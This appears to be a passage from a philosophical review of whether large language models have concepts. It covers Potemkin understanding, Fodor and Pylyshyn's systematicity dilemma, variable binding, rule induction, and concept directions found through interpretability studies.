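On the definition theory, someone who has the right definition can use it to sort things. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then tested the models on the same concepts in three other ways, counting only cases where the model had given a correct definition.

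| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered that it didn't.

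Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such failures undermine the use of human exams to test models. An exam includes only a few of the questions one could ask about a concept. This works for people because they misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and well-chosen questions expose them. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that a model will get other questions about the concept right.

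The argument is sound, but the experiment doesn't show how much the models differed from people. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they didn't measure how often people make them. People also misapply rules they can state, as did the adults in Lupyan's study who called 798 odd. Rhymes and syllables may be unusually hard for models because they process pieces of words rather than sounds, but that wouldn't explain mistakes about game theory.

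In another test, models produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. Given this difference, and because all these models date from early 2025 or before, current models may not fail as often.

The failures that are real matter more on some theories of concepts than on others. They are evidence that the models don't sort by the definitions they state. Fodor could say that a model has the concept but uses it badly, since he denied that having a concept consists in being able to sort things. He would still need a link between the model's symbol and slant rhymes, and frequent sorting errors make that link harder to establish.

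### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper was an attack on connectionism, the view that networks of simple units provide a new theory of how the mind works. Their argument amounts to a dilemma:

1. Either a network's representations have parts, and its processes respond to how the parts are arranged, or they don't.
2. If they don't, the network can't explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
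3. If they do, the network is only one way of building a system of symbols, much as a circuit board is one way of running a program.
4. So networks either fail to explain thought or leave the symbolic theory of thought as it was.

The second premise is compatible with some networks being systematic. A designer could train a network to handle both sentences about John and Mary, but could just as easily train one to handle only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory on which systematicity doesn't arise by accident.

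For a long time, test results seemed to place networks on the first side of the dilemma. In a typical test, researchers train a network on some combinations of familiar words and then give it new combinations of the same words. Studies from 2020 found that networks often failed such tests. In 2023, Lake and Baroni greatly improved the results by designing the training to teach networks how to combine words. Dziri and colleagues found that same year that language models still did worse on problems that required more steps.

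These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026 models proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades. Such proofs require combining ideas in new ways over many steps, so the objection that networks can't do this in practice is no longer plausible. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still ask whether the models succeed by using symbols. Language models also learn from text by people who think systematically, which may explain why the models are systematic, but it doesn't explain why people think that way.

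### How a network keeps track of variables

Anyone who says that networks use symbols has to explain how they bind a variable to a value, such as the role of lover to John. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small network from scratch on programs of 17 lines. A shorter program of this kind might contain the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j, mixed with irrelevant ones, and end with a query for the value of w. To answer, the network has to trace w to j, j to k, and k to 2.

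The network learned this in three stages. At first it learned only that the answer was a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It then began to pick numbers from the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains tended to start there. Much later in training, its accuracy rose to more than 99.9% on programs it hadn't seen, wherever the answer was.

Wu and colleagues confirmed the method by intervening in the network. They ran it on a program whose chain started with, say, b = 8, and again with a different number in place of 8. They copied part of the network's inner state from the second run into the first. If the output switched to the new number, that part must have been carrying the value. They repeated this at each position and layer, which let them follow the number along the chain from one variable to the next.

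The network had therefore learned to use its vectors as memory, storing values and retrieving them when needed, without a built-in mechanism for this. That supports the third premise, because the result looks like a small symbolic computer. But the network also kept its earlier shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it often took it directly, and it used the general method only where the shortcut would fail, whereas a classical program would normally treat every line alike.

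This network only ran programs, but *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looks for binding in models that had learned from ordinary text, using prompts that say where two people live and then ask about one of them. Pythia, a model with about a billion parameters, gave the right city 49% of the time. Disabling five of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, reduced this to 33%. Disabling the heads that a similar search found in another model, OLMoE, made almost no difference. OLMoE relied on heads that pass information on from the previous word. Two models can therefore do the same task by different means, so finding a mechanism in one doesn't show that models in general bind variables that way.

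### Learning what "wudsy" means

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tried to escape the dilemma by rejecting its third premise. A network might learn something like AND and OR that does only part of what the logical operators do, or that works only with certain subjects. The network would then be a new theory of thought and would explain how people could acquire these operators without being born with them.

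Loo and colleagues used a task that Piantadosi and others had given to people in 2016. The learner sees small sets of shapes that vary in size and colour, decides which ones are "wudsy", and is told the right answers after each set. Some of the 112 rules for what counts as "wudsy" need only AND, OR and NOT, such as "circle or blue". Others compare an object with the rest of its set, such as "the same colour as another object". Loo and colleagues described the shapes to the models in words. The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, and includes a Bayesian program that has built-in logical operators and searches for the most probable rule.

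| Learner | Rules with only AND, OR and NOT | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| people | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 97% | 78% |
| Bayesian program | 99% | 88% |

The models did about as well as people, but GPT-4 didn't seem to reach its answers as the Bayesian program did. When asked for the rule it was using, GPT-4 gave one that matched 96% of its own answers on the simpler rules. By the end, it had stated a rule equivalent to the right one for 44% of the simpler rules and none of the other rules. The Bayesian program did so for 82% of the simpler rules. GPT-4's rules were usually long lists of cases. For the rule "same colour as another object", it proposed large circles, medium triangles, and small circles that aren't green.

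To compare the course of learning, Loo and colleagues trained Gemma-7B further on people's answers. It then accounted for 85% of the variation in people's answers to new sets of objects, a better fit than the Bayesian program's. A version trained on the correct answers was right 93% of the time but accounted for only 58% of the variation in people's answers, so the close fit wasn't simply a result of learning the rules. The close fit also held for 20 rules that the researchers had left out of the training, but not for rules about which colour or shape was in the minority or majority, which used ideas absent from the training rules.

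Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, may build rules by adding one case after another. This is possible, but their argument combines results from two models. GPT-4 stated the unusual rules, while Gemma-7B fitted the human data and might have used different rules. The study does show that a network can match people on a task that theorists had explained with a built-in language of thought, but it does not settle whether the network has acquired such a language. The task also does not test reference to anything beyond the descriptions, because whether something is "wudsy" depends only on the words for size, colour and shape.

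### Concepts as directions

Much recent work looks for concepts as directions in a model's space of vectors. Suppose the direction for "can fly" is (0.6, 0.8), and anything that scores at least 3 along it counts as able to fly. A robin at (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, so it counts. A penguin at (3, −1) scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, so it doesn't. (All these numbers are invented.)

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that a concept is the region where several such conditions hold at once. BIRD might be the region for things that can fly, have feathers and lay eggs. A narrower concept, such as EAGLE, adds conditions and so occupies part of that region. This is close to the definition theory, although scores along each direction are graded, as prototype theorists would expect.

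Xiong tested three open models on animals, plants, food, events and kinds of cognition. For animals, the directions used to assign attributes scored 82% to 83% on a measure that counts both missed and wrongly assigned attributes, compared with 45% for random directions. The directions also helped to recover which categories include which others. The best model scored 77% on this task for animals, using the same kind of measure, and scores were lower for abstract subjects. But the attribute labels came from GPT-4o, so the test partly measures agreement between models.

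The proposal is less successful at combining concepts. Something that is both A and B should have all the attributes of both, but Xiong's score takes the lower of the two values for each attribute, the same minimum rule that caused problems in fuzzy logic. The top matches for something that is both a horse and a zebra included "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra. Similarity to both concepts would explain these answers better than logical combination does.

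Other researchers have found directions for more abstract concepts. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, identified directions that separate possible events from impossible and nonsensical ones, and used them to model people's graded judgements. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in seven open models. To prevent the probes from relying on sentence structure, they paired sentences such as one in which Jake aims to reach a million followers with one in which Sarah needs her followers to see something. Probes with fewer than 80 adjustable numbers still told the sentences apart well. As a model read a story, the ambition probe's output rose at sentences that implied ambition and fell afterwards.

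These findings show that the models' vectors carry the information, but only an intervention can show that the models use it. In the best-known case, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe the tests in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The direction was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, though similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it weakly. When the researchers amplified the direction, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge. For example, when asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

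This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to produce text about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz think such directions function similarly to human concepts, because each one brings together many different ways a thing can appear. Pictures also weaken the objection that cows can affect a model only through text, since they provide a second route. But the intervention doesn't settle what the direction represents. Weak activity for another bridge could be a mistake, or it could be a correct response from a state that represents resemblance to the Golden Gate Bridge. The answer about McDonald's doesn't help decide between these readings, because the researchers caused that error by changing the model.

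### Whether different models share concepts

Fodor insisted that different people must be able to share a concept, and the same question arises for models. Researchers usually find directions like the one for the bridge by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each of the model's vectors as a sum of a few features. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, points out that only a fraction of the features reappear when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Some features may therefore come from the method rather than the model. Shani adds that nothing in the design of current models guarantees that the features combine systematically, and proposes building explicit concepts into models rather than searching for them afterwards.

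The relations among a model's vectors may be more stable than its individual features. Xu and colleagues compared LLaMA3-70B with 66 other open models by checking whether things close together in one model's space were also close together in another's. Models that were better at naming a thing from its description had more similar patterns of distances. Models whose patterns were more like LLaMA3-70B's also did better on other tests of language and reasoning (a correlation of 0.83).

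Fodor and Lepore objected to Churchland that two spaces can be compared only if they have the same dimensions. Comparing the distances within each space partly answers this objection, because it can be done even if the dimensions differ. But Xu and colleagues could match a point in one model with a point in another only because both models had received the same description. If nobody knew which inputs had produced the patterns of distances, their similarity alone wouldn't show that both models were representing cheetahs.
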